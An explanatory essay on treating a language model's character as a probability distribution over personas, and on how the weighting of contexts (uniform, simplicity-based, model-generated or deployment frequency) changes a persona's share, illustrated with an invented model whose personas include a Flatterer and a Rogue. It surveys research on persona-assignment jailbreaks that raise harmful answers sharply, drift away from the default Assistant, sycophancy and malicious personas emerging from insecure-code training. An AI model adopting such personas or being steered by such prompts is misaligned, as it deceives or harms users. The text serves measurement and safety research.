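# How to weight contexts when a language model's character is defined as a distribution over personas

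## What does it mean to call a model's character a distribution over personas?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece (a token) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and the context. The parameters are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. The context is everything the model receives before it responds. In a chat product, this includes a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product, which the user usually does not see), the earlier turns of the conversation and the latest message.

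People often describe language models as having a character, such as warm, blunt or too quick to agree. These descriptions are useful because they help predict how a model will respond to requests nobody has tried yet. But the same model can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a swindler in the next, if someone asks for a swindler. Researchers use the word persona for a recognisable pattern of traits, values and manner that a model enacts in a response or a conversation. One way to account for this variation is to define a model's character as a probability distribution over personas, with most of the probability on the tutor, for example, and a little on the swindler. The difficulty is that these probabilities depend on which contexts one counts and how heavily one counts each.

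### How a text predictor comes to play an assistant

Training has two main phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and forum threads continue. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some representation of what people are like. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want. It has to do the same for a known politician giving a speech or people quarreling online. By the end of pre-training, the model can imitate a huge range of characters, and nothing in particular makes it favor one over another.

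A model at this stage can already serve as a crude assistant if the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model fill in the Assistant's lines. In the second phase, post-training, developers adjust the model's parameters using many such dialogues so that the Assistant's lines become more helpful, accurate and harmless. The Assistant is then the character that users meet by default.

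Post-trained models can still take on other personas when prompted. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) used system prompts to request five undesirable personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil) from six post-trained models. It collected 400 in-character responses for each combination of model and persona, adapting the prompts for the evil persona where the first round yielded too few. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) tested three models on harmful questions. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked directly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a system prompt first assigned a persona likely to comply.

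A model can drift from its default persona even when nobody asks it to adopt another. Lu and colleagues also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked a direction in the models' internal activity that separates the default Assistant from other roles. The models stayed in the Assistant's range during coding and writing help, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI itself. Such internal drift need not produce bad behaviour, but in a separate test, a model's position along this direction correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers one turn later. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default persona.

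### The persona selection model

The idea that a chatbot has a spread of characters is older than the current generation of models. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a dialogue agent to an improvising performer who has not committed to a part in advance. The agent generates "a distribution of characters" and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. Marks and colleagues claim no originality for the thought, but they give it a definite form, which they call the persona selection model. It has four parts:

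1. Pre-training teaches the model a distribution over personas. Implicit in it are many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like: helpful, rude, manipulative.
2. Post-training updates this distribution, with the training examples as evidence. Suppose an example pairs an input with a certain output. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would have given that output gain probability, and hypotheses on which it would have done something else lose it.
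3. The result is a posterior distribution (the statistician's term for what remains after updating on evidence) over Assistant personas. Since it is still a distribution, both chance and whatever information the context supplies affect which persona appears on a given occasion.
4. The traits of that persona largely determine how the AI assistant behaves.

On the persona selection model, the second step explains why models trained to insert security holes into code, and on nothing else unusual, sometimes produce text expressing a wish to harm people. A programmer who plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training examples raise the probability of malicious personas in general.

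The third step matters most for the question of character, and other researchers have put it into mathematics and tested it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the probability of an output *y* in a context *x* as a mixture over latent concepts *c*, which may be personas:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | c) p(c | x) dc, where p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) p(c)

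Each persona has a starting probability, p(c). The context then acts as evidence: the better it fits a persona, the more that persona's probability rises. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered yes or no when asked if it would make certain statements, some of them typical of a narcissist or a psychopath. Before each question, the researchers placed up to 128 exchanges in which the answers matched the persona. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. A Bayesian model fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. Yes-or-no answers capture only a small part of personality, but the experiment shows that the probability of a persona-typical answer can go from low to high without any change to the model's parameters.

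On Marks and colleagues' account, post-training leaves a distribution over Assistant personas, and the context conditions it further. They explicitly do not claim that the Assistant is a single, coherent persona that stays the same across contexts. They also leave open whether personas explain everything an AI assistant does, and they allow that post-training can teach abilities that no imitated character had. They accept that the model may simulate the Assistant badly, and that it sometimes stops simulating any character. For example, a model told to repeat one word many times can end up emitting text that resembles its training data.

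One reader of *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected that the picture of a model as a neutral simulator of many characters is out of date. The reader argued that heavy training on tasks where a model sees the results of its own actions produces a central "I" character, roughly as a human has one self and can still do impressions. If so, one persona will dominate in most contexts, but the model's character is still a distribution over personas, because the model can still play arbitrary characters.

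### The formula

The model's conditional profile, written p(k | x), is a function that gives the probability of each persona *k* in any context *x*. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar construction, but with a continuous persona state that depends on the task and the context instead of a list of named personas.

One can estimate the conditional profile by repeated sampling. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, fix the prompt and sampling settings, run the model many times in fresh sessions, group the responses by kind, and count each group. If 970 of 1,000 responses in some context come from a helpful persona, the estimate for that persona in that context is 0.97. They acknowledge, among other limitations, that a finite sample may miss rare personas.

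A conditional profile is a very long table, with a row for every possible context. To get from there to "the model's character", in the singular, one has to average the rows:

**P(k) = Σₓ m(x) · p(k | x)**

Here m(x) is the weighting, which gives each context a non-negative number for how much it counts, with the numbers adding up to 1. P(k) is the overall share of persona *k* in the model, and the shares of all the personas form the persona distribution. For example, if there are only two contexts, with weights 0.25 and 0.75, and a persona appears in them with probability 0.8 and 0.4, its overall share is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the two weights are swapped, the share becomes 0.7, even though the model has not changed.

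The conditional profile also depends on a rule for sorting responses into personas. A model's parameters and sampling settings fix the probability of each response, but someone has to supply the sorting rule. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat the grouping of responses as part of the measuring instrument, which itself needs validating. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, another language model judged whether each response was fully in role, somewhat in role or not in role. The middle label covers cases such as a model that is told to be a lawyer and replies that it is a language model which can provide legal advice. Counting that reply as the lawyer rather than the Assistant changes the totals. Li and colleagues avoid the sharp boundary by scoring how strongly a response expresses a persona, from 0 to 1, and taking the expected score at a fixed context. A sorting rule also needs a label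 for responses that express no persona, or the probabilities will not add up to 1.

There is no agreed rule for what counts as a persona. Warncke and colleagues define personas "loosely as collections of correlated propensities", and a later post, *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026), lists the search for a good mathematical framing among the open problems. Even if everyone agreed on how to label personas, the problem of how to weight contexts would remain, and it is easier to see with the labels held fixed.

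"Character" can also mean a pattern of dispositions rather than any kind of average. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) starts from users who read an unfamiliar response and recognise the manner of Claude, Anthropic's model. If such judgments hold up in blind tests, which Loi has not run, the best explanation may be an organised set of dispositions that appears across many tasks and supports expectations about new ones. One could then ask whether a given response displays this pattern without asking how often the model's responses do. Defining character as a distribution over personas assumes less about what unites a persona, but it involves estimating how often each persona appears, which requires a weighting of contexts.

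### Two sources of spread

Two very different models can have the same persona distribution, such as half tutor and half swindler, when averaged over two equally weighted contexts. Within each context, one model plays each persona half the time. The other model always plays the tutor in one context and the swindler in the other.

Statistics has a standard way to tell them apart, the law of total variance. For a single persona *k* it reads:

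P(k)(1 − P(k)) = Σₓ m(x) · p(k | x)(1 − p(k | x)) + Σₓ m(x) · (p(k | x) − P(k))²

The left side measures the uncertainty about whether persona *k* will appear when the context is unknown. The first term on the right is the part due to chance within a fixed context, and the second is the part due to variation between contexts. The left side is 0.25 for both models, but all of it comes from chance in the coin-flipper and from variation between contexts in the predictable model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of models' test scores in the same way, into a part from sampling different answers to the same question and a part from differences in difficulty between questions.

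The weighting of contexts matters only when the rows of the table differ. The coin-flipper's rows are all the same, so every weighting gives the same average. For the other model, changing the weighting can make the swindler's share any number from 0 to 1. A thousand more runs in the same context would reduce the sampling error in that row but would not reduce the uncertainty about the other rows.

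How large the second source is in real models depends on what one measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), which measured the originality and number of models' ideas rather than their personas, reports that differences between prompts explained about 36% of the variance in originality, while chance within a model explained roughly 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts explained 4% and chance 34%. Most of the remainder was due to the choice of model.

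*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to character by studying the preferences that models express. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Changing the task affected the choices far more than rewording the question or changing the sampling temperature. Broad priorities held steady across tasks, but the implied exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The bare question behaved like another context with its own preferences, not like an average of the others. If a persona's values are part of what defines it, these results suggest that much of the distribution's spread is between contexts, which is the part that the weighting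 affects.

### What the parameters leave open

Once the labels and sampling settings are chosen, the model's parameters determine p(k | x) for every context, including contexts no one will ever write. They don't determine the weights m(x) in the same way. People's behavior determines how often a model is asked for help with a spreadsheet or faces an attempt to trick it into playing a criminal. Those frequencies may have no bearing on how much each case should count in a judgment of the model's character.

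There is a natural reply. The persona selection model already speaks of a distribution over personas that exists before any conversation begins, and Bigelow and colleagues have a symbol for it, p(c). Why not call that the model's character and dispense with the weighting? The answer lies in the probability calculus. In a Bayesian model the starting probability of a persona equals the average of its probabilities given each possible context, when each context counts in proportion to how probable the model itself makes it:

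p(c) = Σₓ p(x) · p(c | x)

So the starting distribution is a persona distribution with one particular weighting of contexts built in. A language model assigns probabilities to texts, including possible prompts, and we could use those probabilities as the weights. But they come from the mix of documents and dialogues in training, and we would need an argument that this mix is the right one for judging character. Using an empty prompt doesn't avoid the choice of weighting, because an empty prompt is also a context.

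The mix of contexts in training differs from the mix in use. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) offers this difference as an explanation of why models' prose has more headings and lists, and fewer semicolons, than the text they learned from. On this account, the models learned correctly how people write in each kind of document. But training text contains documents of every kind, while users mostly elicit formal explanation, which is full of headings. The overall style changes because the contexts are weighted differently, even though the conditional probabilities are the same. A change in weighting could also affect how much a model flatters users.

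Several weightings are defensible. One could weight all contexts equally, weight them by how often they occur in actual use, or give the most weight to those that bring out the model's worst behavior. To compare these options on the same set of made-up numbers, we can use an invented model, model A, which has three personas. Helper is the Assistant as its developers intended it, Flatterer tells users what they want to hear, and Rogue pursues harmful or deceitful ends. Contexts come in four kinds: ordinary requests, personal conversations in which the user confides or seeks reassurance, requests to play a role, and hostile prompts written to make the model misbehave.

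| Kind of context | Helper | Flatterer | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Personal conversations | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Requested role-play | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hostile prompts | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The table is model A's conditional profile. Each row adds up to 1, and the example assumes that all contexts of one kind behave alike; otherwise each row would itself be an average and would need its own weighting. The table shows both sources of spread. In a personal conversation, either Helper or Flatterer may reply, with odds of seven to three. Rogue never appears in the first two kinds of context but appears about half the time under hostile prompts, so its overall share depends heavily on the weight given to the last two rows. The numbers also depend on the labelling rule. Here, a villain played at the user's request counts as Rogue, but a different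 judge might have labelled some of those performances Helper because the user had asked for them.

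## Is there a neutral weighting that treats all prompts alike?

The uniform weighting counts all prompts equally, which is appealing because nobody has to defend favoring some over others. Someone still has to decide what gets an equal share: every possible string of text, every string up to some maximum length, or every kind of context on a list.

### Equal weight for every string

A context is a finite string of tokens. There are infinitely many such strings, but they can be numbered, starting with the one-token strings, then the two-token strings, and so on. No probability measure gives all of them the same weight *w*. If *w* is greater than 0, any set of more than 1/*w* strings has a total weight above 1. If *w* is 0, the total is 0 + 0 + … = 0, when it should be 1.

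The second step relies on countable additivity, the rule that the weight of a numbered infinite collection is the sum of its members' weights. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel mentions a way out that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti favored, requiring additivity only for finite collections. Each string can then have weight 0 while all of them together have weight 1. But every finite set of strings would also have weight 0, including the set of all prompts that anyone has ever sent or will ever send to a model, so the model's replies to those prompts would make no difference to its character.

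The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that ordinary probabilities can only approximate a flat distribution over an infinite set, using a series of flatter and flatter distributions. For prompts, one such series comes from giving equal weight to all strings up to a maximum length and then raising the maximum. Real models have limited context, so there is some reason to stop at a particular length, and a uniform weighting over the strings up to that length does exist.

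A uniform weighting over all strings up to a fixed length puts almost all its weight on meaningless ones. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the limit is 100 tokens, about a paragraph. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ strings of exactly 100 tokens. (Shorter strings hardly matter, because each extra token multiplies the number of strings by 100,000.) Suppose also that 1,000 tokens would make sense at each point in a text. Then 1,000¹⁰⁰ = 10³⁰⁰ of the strings make sense, or one in 10²⁰⁰. The conclusion doesn't depend on these illustrative numbers. Even if half the vocabulary made sense at every step, fewer than one string in 10³⁰ would be meaningful.

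So a persona distribution under this weighting describes how the model responds to gibberish. Together, the four kinds of context in model A's table would have almost no weight. The weighting also depends on the unit used to measure length. Models have different token vocabularies, so "all strings of up to 100 tokens" is a different set of texts for each model, and "all strings of up to 400 characters" is different again.

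Excluding gibberish would not help much, even if there were a clear rule for it. If each step had 1,000 sensible continuations, 99.9% of the sensible strings would still have the maximum length. For a model with a million-token context, nearly all the weight would be on prompts as long as several novels.

### Equal weight for every kind of prompt

A more practical approach is to list the kinds of prompt that matter and weight each kind equally. For model A, Helper's share is the plain average of its column, (0.97 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.6425. Flatterer's share is 0.1325 and Rogue's is 0.225.

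Suppose someone finds ordinary requests too broad a category and splits them into coding and writing. Model A behaves the same way in both, so the table gains a second copy of its first row. Helper's share rises to 0.708 and Rogue's falls to 0.18. A security specialist might instead keep ordinary requests as one category and split the hostile prompts into single-message tricks and slow persuasion over many turns. If model A again behaves the same way in both, Rogue's share is 0.28.

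| List of kinds | Helper | Flatterer | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.6425 | 0.1325 | 0.225 |
| Ordinary requests split in two | 0.708 | 0.112 | 0.18 |
| Hostile prompts split in two | 0.594 | 0.126 | 0.28 |

The model is the same in all three rows, and more splitting moves the numbers further. With *n* kinds of ordinary request and one of each other kind, Rogue's share is 0.9 / (n + 3), which approaches 0 as *n* grows. With *n* kinds of hostile prompt instead, it is (0.4 + 0.5n) / (n + 3), which approaches 0.5. Splitting can reproduce any weighting that gives each of the four kinds a positive fraction. For example, listing seven kinds of ordinary request gives ordinary requests 70% and the others 10% each. The rule that every kind counts equally therefore hardly constrains the result until somebody settles on a list of kinds.

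### The principle of indifference

This difficulty is well known in the philosophy of probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the idea that if we know of no reason to favor one of several alternatives, each has the same probability. It is why people give each face of a die a probability of 1/6. The principle is about how likely things are, and a weighting is about how much contexts should count, but the argument for equal treatment is the same and has the same problem.

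*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2006) repeats one of Keynes's examples. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. By the principle of indifference, the probability of France is 1/3. But if we describe the options as France and the British Isles, it is 1/2. Splitting model A's ordinary requests has the same effect as splitting the British Isles into Ireland and Great Britain.

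The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had already found a version of the problem for continuous quantities in the 1880s. If a square's side is between 0 and 2 centimeters and every length is equally likely, the probability that the side is under 1 centimeter is 1/2. But the square's area is between 0 and 4 square centimeters, and the side is under 1 centimeter exactly when the area is under 1 square centimeter. If every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Nothing in the question favors length over area, so the principle gives two different probabilities for the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that with cubes instead of squares, one can also start from volume and get 1/8.

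Contexts have features like this too. Suppose a model flatters users only after turn 50, and conversations run from 1 to 100 turns. If every length gets equal weight, about half of the weight falls on conversations long enough for flattery. If every doubling of length gets equal weight instead, so that the range from 10 to 20 turns counts as much as the range from 50 to 100, only about 15% of the weight falls on those conversations.

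Defenders of the principle have tried several repairs. Keynes wanted to ban its use when two descriptions differ only in how they split or merge the same alternatives. That would work if the alternatives had a natural smallest unit. For prompts, that unit is the individual string, but weighting all strings equally again puts most of the weight on gibberish.

Another idea is that one description may be more fundamental than the other, so that we should spread probability evenly over the side of a square, for example, and not over its area. Norton replies with a puzzle about a glass of wine and water in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2, so the two descriptions are symmetric and neither can be more fundamental. Yet the probability that there is at least as much wine as water is 1/3 if we spread probability evenly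 over the first ratio, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over the second.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed looking for symmetries in the problem itself. If a question leaves some detail open, the answer should be the same however one fills it in. Jaynes applied this to a puzzle from Bertrand, who asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it, and found three answers: 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4. Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws onto the circle, required the answer not to depend on the circle's exact position or size, and got 1/2. Shackel objects that this solves the problem of tossed straws, which is narrower than the one Bertrand posed. For prompts, it is hard to see where the symmetry would come from. Swapping the labels on a die changes nothing because its faces are physically alike, but anyone who lists contexts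 knows that coding requests and attempts at manipulation differ.

Averaging over all possible weightings, on the grounds that there is no reason to prefer any of them, does not solve the problem either. Shackel considers this approach for Bertrand's chords and finds that the same problem arises again, because one now needs a way to spread weight evenly over the weightings. In Model A, if every way of dividing the weight among the four kinds of context counts equally, the average weight is 1/4 for each kind and Rogue's share is 0.225. After ordinary requests are split in two, the average is 1/5 for each kind and Rogue's share is 0.18. These are the same shares that equal weighting gives.

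The principle still works when the problem specifies the possibilities. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the probability of picking the right door is 1/3. Norton argues that we can assign equal probabilities only if we know enough to identify the right way to divide up the possibilities. Norton concludes that a probability distribution can't represent complete ignorance, because someone completely ignorant would have to treat "France" and "the British Isles" alike, and also treat "the British Isles" and "Ireland" alike, even though Ireland is part of the British Isles. If Norton is right, no weighting can express complete neutrality about contexts, because the weights of the parts must add up to the weight of the whole. An evaluator can still weight the kinds on a list equally, but needs a reason for choosing that list, and this reason determines the result.

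### A list of 275 roles

In their study of the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues used such a list to map the personas that a model can adopt. They worked with another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to choose 275 roles, from gamer and consultant to oracle, ghost and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. The researchers asked the model under study 240 questions under each system prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged its internal activity over the responses that another model judged to be in role, producing one vector (a long list of numbers) for each role. They also collected 1,200 responses from the model in its default state. The Assistant Axis is the model's average internal activity in that default state minus the average of the vectors for roles that it fully adopted.

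That second average counts every role on the list equally, so a leviathan counts as much as a tutor, no matter how rarely anyone asks for a leviathan. A role needed only ten suitable responses to qualify, so one that the model adopted ten times could count as much as one it adopted every time. If the researchers had doubled the list by adding only different kinds of teacher, the average would have moved halfway toward the typical teacher, and the axis would have pointed in a somewhat different direction.

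How much the axis depends on the list of roles is an empirical question. This axis, the main direction of variation among the role vectors, was much the same in all three models tested, with correlations above 0.92, but all three used the same list, so this is little evidence about other lists. Lu and colleagues provide better evidence by repeating the whole procedure with 240 traits in place of the roles. Again, the main direction had Assistant-like qualities such as "calm" and "methodical" at one end, and qualities such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. The researchers also limited how far the internal activity of two of the models could move along the axis, which cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on four standard tests. So the axis probably reflects something real about these models, even though the researchers call their set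 of roles "likely incomplete" and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona.

Many lists of roles may give nearly the same axis, but a persona's share depends on the list. A single split moved Rogue's share in model A from 0.225 to 0.18. Lu and colleagues don't try to estimate how much of a model's character each persona makes up, and their prompts would be a poor basis for doing so because the default state would be only one of 276 conditions.

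Shorter lists restrict the possible findings more. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examines the features active inside a model when it plays the Assistant or one of four role-play characters: Jamy, Jane, Robot and Poppy. One of its measures identifies the character most similar to the Assistant, but only from those four. The study also finds that all four characters share 34, 30 and 12 features at three successive depths in the model. Adding a fifth character could only lower these counts or leave them unchanged.

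Some researchers put less weight on absolute rates for their own reasons. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measures how much particular changes to a situation raise or lower the rate of misbehavior.

### Weighting prompts by simplicity

Another approach accepts unequal weights but derives them from something other than human preferences, such as simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* on some chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most long strings have no such pattern, so printing them takes a program about as long as the string itself. The simplicity weighting gives each string a weight proportional to 2^(−K(x)), so each extra bit in the shortest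 program halves the weight. These weights have a finite total even over infinitely many strings, so one can scale them to add up to 1 without setting a maximum string length.

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who used it in the 1960s as a starting point for predicting any sequence of data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns it into a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter want to measure how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, but there are infinitely many environments, so they cannot weight them all equally. They weight them by simplicity:

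Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. The formula has the same form as the one for the persona distribution. Both average results across situations, using weights that the results don't determine.

This weighting would give odd results for prompts. The heaviest contexts would include the empty prompt, a single letter, and the same word repeated a thousand times. A request for help with a particular employment contract would get very little weight, because it contains details that no short program can produce. Gibberish would still get significant weight in total, because there are so many long random strings, even though each one has a tiny weight.

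Legg and Hutter also have a reason for favoring simplicity that does not apply to prompts. An agent in an unknown environment has to guess what it is like, and most people think it rational to prefer the simplest guess that fits the evidence. Weighting simple environments more heavily rewards agents that follow this rule. But a prompt is not a guess, and there is no obvious reason why a model's reply to a simple prompt should reveal more about its character than its reply to a complicated one.

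The weighting is not fully neutral even for its original purpose, because K depends on the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Solomonoff's method of prediction still works despite this. Any such machine can simulate any other with the right translation program, so switching machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits. The limit on the number of mistakes the method makes on a predictable sequence therefore shifts only by a constant, and with enough data the method overcomes a poor initial weighting.

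An average over prompts has no long run in which the effect of the chosen machine can fade. If the translation program is 100 bits long, the weight of a prompt can change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of machine can also drastically change an agent's score on the measure of intelligence. The paper focuses on AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to get the most reward on average under a simplicity weighting. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible when measured on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward forever. On a machine that puts almost all of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores nearly 0, while any agent that starts differently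 scores nearly 1. They also prove that any agent a computer program could implement, even one that does nothing, is almost as intelligent as possible on some machine.

In the same way, the choice of reference machine can make Rogue's share of model A large or small. If the machine gives 99% of the weight to one hostile prompt, Rogue's share is at least 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If it gives 99% to a single ordinary request, Rogue's share is at most 0.01.

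These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. Two ordinary programming languages would probably both count a thousand repetitions of a word as simple. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt, which Leike and Hutter call "remarkable but unsuccessful", was to weight machines by how easily they can imitate one another and look for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. One could instead require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Even after choosing a machine, an evaluator would have to approximate K, because no program can compute it exactly for every string.

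### The model's own probabilities

A language model comes with a weighting of its own. Multiplying its probabilities for successive tokens gives the probability of a whole prompt:

p(x) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

The starting distribution over personas in the Bayesian picture, p(c), implicitly weights each prompt by how likely the model is to write it. This weighting avoids several of the problems above, because gibberish gets very little probability and nobody has to draw up a list of kinds or choose a reference machine. If the model repeatedly writes a new user message and then replies to it, the frequencies of the personas in its replies approach the persona distribution under this weighting.

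When developers train a chat model on example dialogues, they usually count only its errors in predicting the Assistant's replies. The model reads the user's messages but isn't directly trained to predict them. It still assigns probabilities to user messages afterwards, but these might be left over from pre-training, or they might have drifted as chat training adjusted the parameters for other purposes.

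Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, found that chat models can still write plausible user messages. They gave the models, mainly two versions of Llama 3, only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models wrote coherent requests, and the researchers collected 4 million of these along with replies. The method worked even for models that hadn't been trained to predict user messages. Xu and colleagues suggest that such models retain an implicit memory of the requests they saw in training, but leave the explanation to future work. The models date from 2024, and the result doesn't establish whether the ability survives the heavier training that newer models receive.

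This weighting would probably favor requests for information, which made up more than half of the set from the larger model. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics came next. A safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the material as potentially harmful. If model A wrote prompts in the same way and hostile ones had a weight of 1%, they would add only 0.005 to Rogue's share. The weighting would therefore reveal little about how a model behaves when someone is trying to corrupt it.

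It may also be a poor guide to long conversations, where personas tend to drift. When Xu and colleagues extended their method to several turns, the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user, and the researchers had to add a system prompt to keep them in that role. System prompts also affect the requests. The model wrote mathematical questions when the system prompt described a chatbot for mathematics, and Chinese ones when it was in Chinese. A model's distribution over user messages therefore depends on what comes before them, so using it as the weighting means choosing a starting context.

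Weighting prompts by how often the model itself writes them faces a deeper objection, which would remain even if every model wrote realistic prompts. Suppose model A has a twin that responds identically to every prompt but writes different prompts when given none. Model A's prompts are 90% ordinary requests, 6% personal conversations, 3% role-play and 1% hostile, while the twin's are 60%, 10%, 20% and 10%. Rogue's share is then 0.017 in model A and 0.13 in the twin. No user could tell the two apart by talking to them, yet by this measure the twin has more than seven times as much Rogue in its character. A developer could also lower the twin's figure to 0.017 by training it to write milder prompts, without changing any of its replies.

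## What character results if prompts count by how often people send them?

The deployment weighting counts each context in proportion to how often it occurs in actual use. If five in every thousand of a model's responses are replies to hostile prompts, hostile prompts get a weight of 0.005. A persona's overall share is then the chance that a response picked at random from the model's real use comes from that persona. Anyone deciding whether to release a model or buy access to it will want a figure like this, because it predicts the behavior users will see.

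Deployment weighting also avoids the main problems with equal weights. Gibberish gets almost no weight because people rarely send it, and splitting a category doesn't change the result. Suppose ordinary requests make up 90% of use and someone splits them into coding (40%) and writing (50%). The two categories still have a total weight of 90%, so if the model behaves the same way in both, every persona keeps its share.

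### One model in two products

Suppose one company offers model A as a general assistant, and another uses it to run a companion app, where people chat with an artificial friend or partner. The two products have these (invented) shares of use:

| Kind of context | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Personal conversations | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Requested role-play | 0.025 | 0.29 |
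| Hostile prompts | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Rogue's share in the general assistant is 0.90 × 0 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.025 × 0.40 + 0.005 × 0.50 = 0.0125. The same sum for each persona and product gives:

| Product | Helper | Flatterer | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 0.9365 | 0.051 | 0.0125 |
| Companion app | 0.693 | 0.186 | 0.121 |

Both products use the same parameters and have the same conditional profile, but Flatterer's share is more than three times as large in the companion app, and Rogue's is almost ten times as large. Hostile prompts explain little of the difference. Role-play that users asked for accounts for 0.116 of Rogue's 0.121 in the companion app, so a labelling rule that counted requested villains as Helper would remove nearly all of Rogue's share there.

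Real products can differ at least this much. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations with ChatGPT. Only 0.4% of messages involved games or role-play, according to a summary of the study by the United Nations University. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models, role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of messages and the other a share of tokens, and OpenRouter's role-play category includes adult content. But those differences probably can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

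The company that runs a product also shapes the contexts, through system prompts and other instructions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical products built on the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction to the model, which answers it directly. The second has the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Evaluators can't tell which behavior patients will get by testing the model alone.

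### Do replies vary with the task in real use?

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used real conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to examine how the values in a model's replies vary with the task. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies involved judgment rather than mainly facts. They used Claude to label the values each reply expressed. Most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

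Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Many other values depended heavily on the task. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" far more than usual when people wanted relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. Even for transparency, the steadiest value, the standard deviation across tasks was 1.23 times the average frequency. Some of that variation may be noise from tasks with few conversations. Still, the 17.4% is an average over tasks that differ a lot, so another week's mix of tasks could change it.

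The replies varied with the users' values too. When Claude supported a user who had expressed some value, its reply expressed the same value 20.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted. Strong resistance occurred in 3.0% of conversations, most typically when users wanted harmful, explicit or unethical content.

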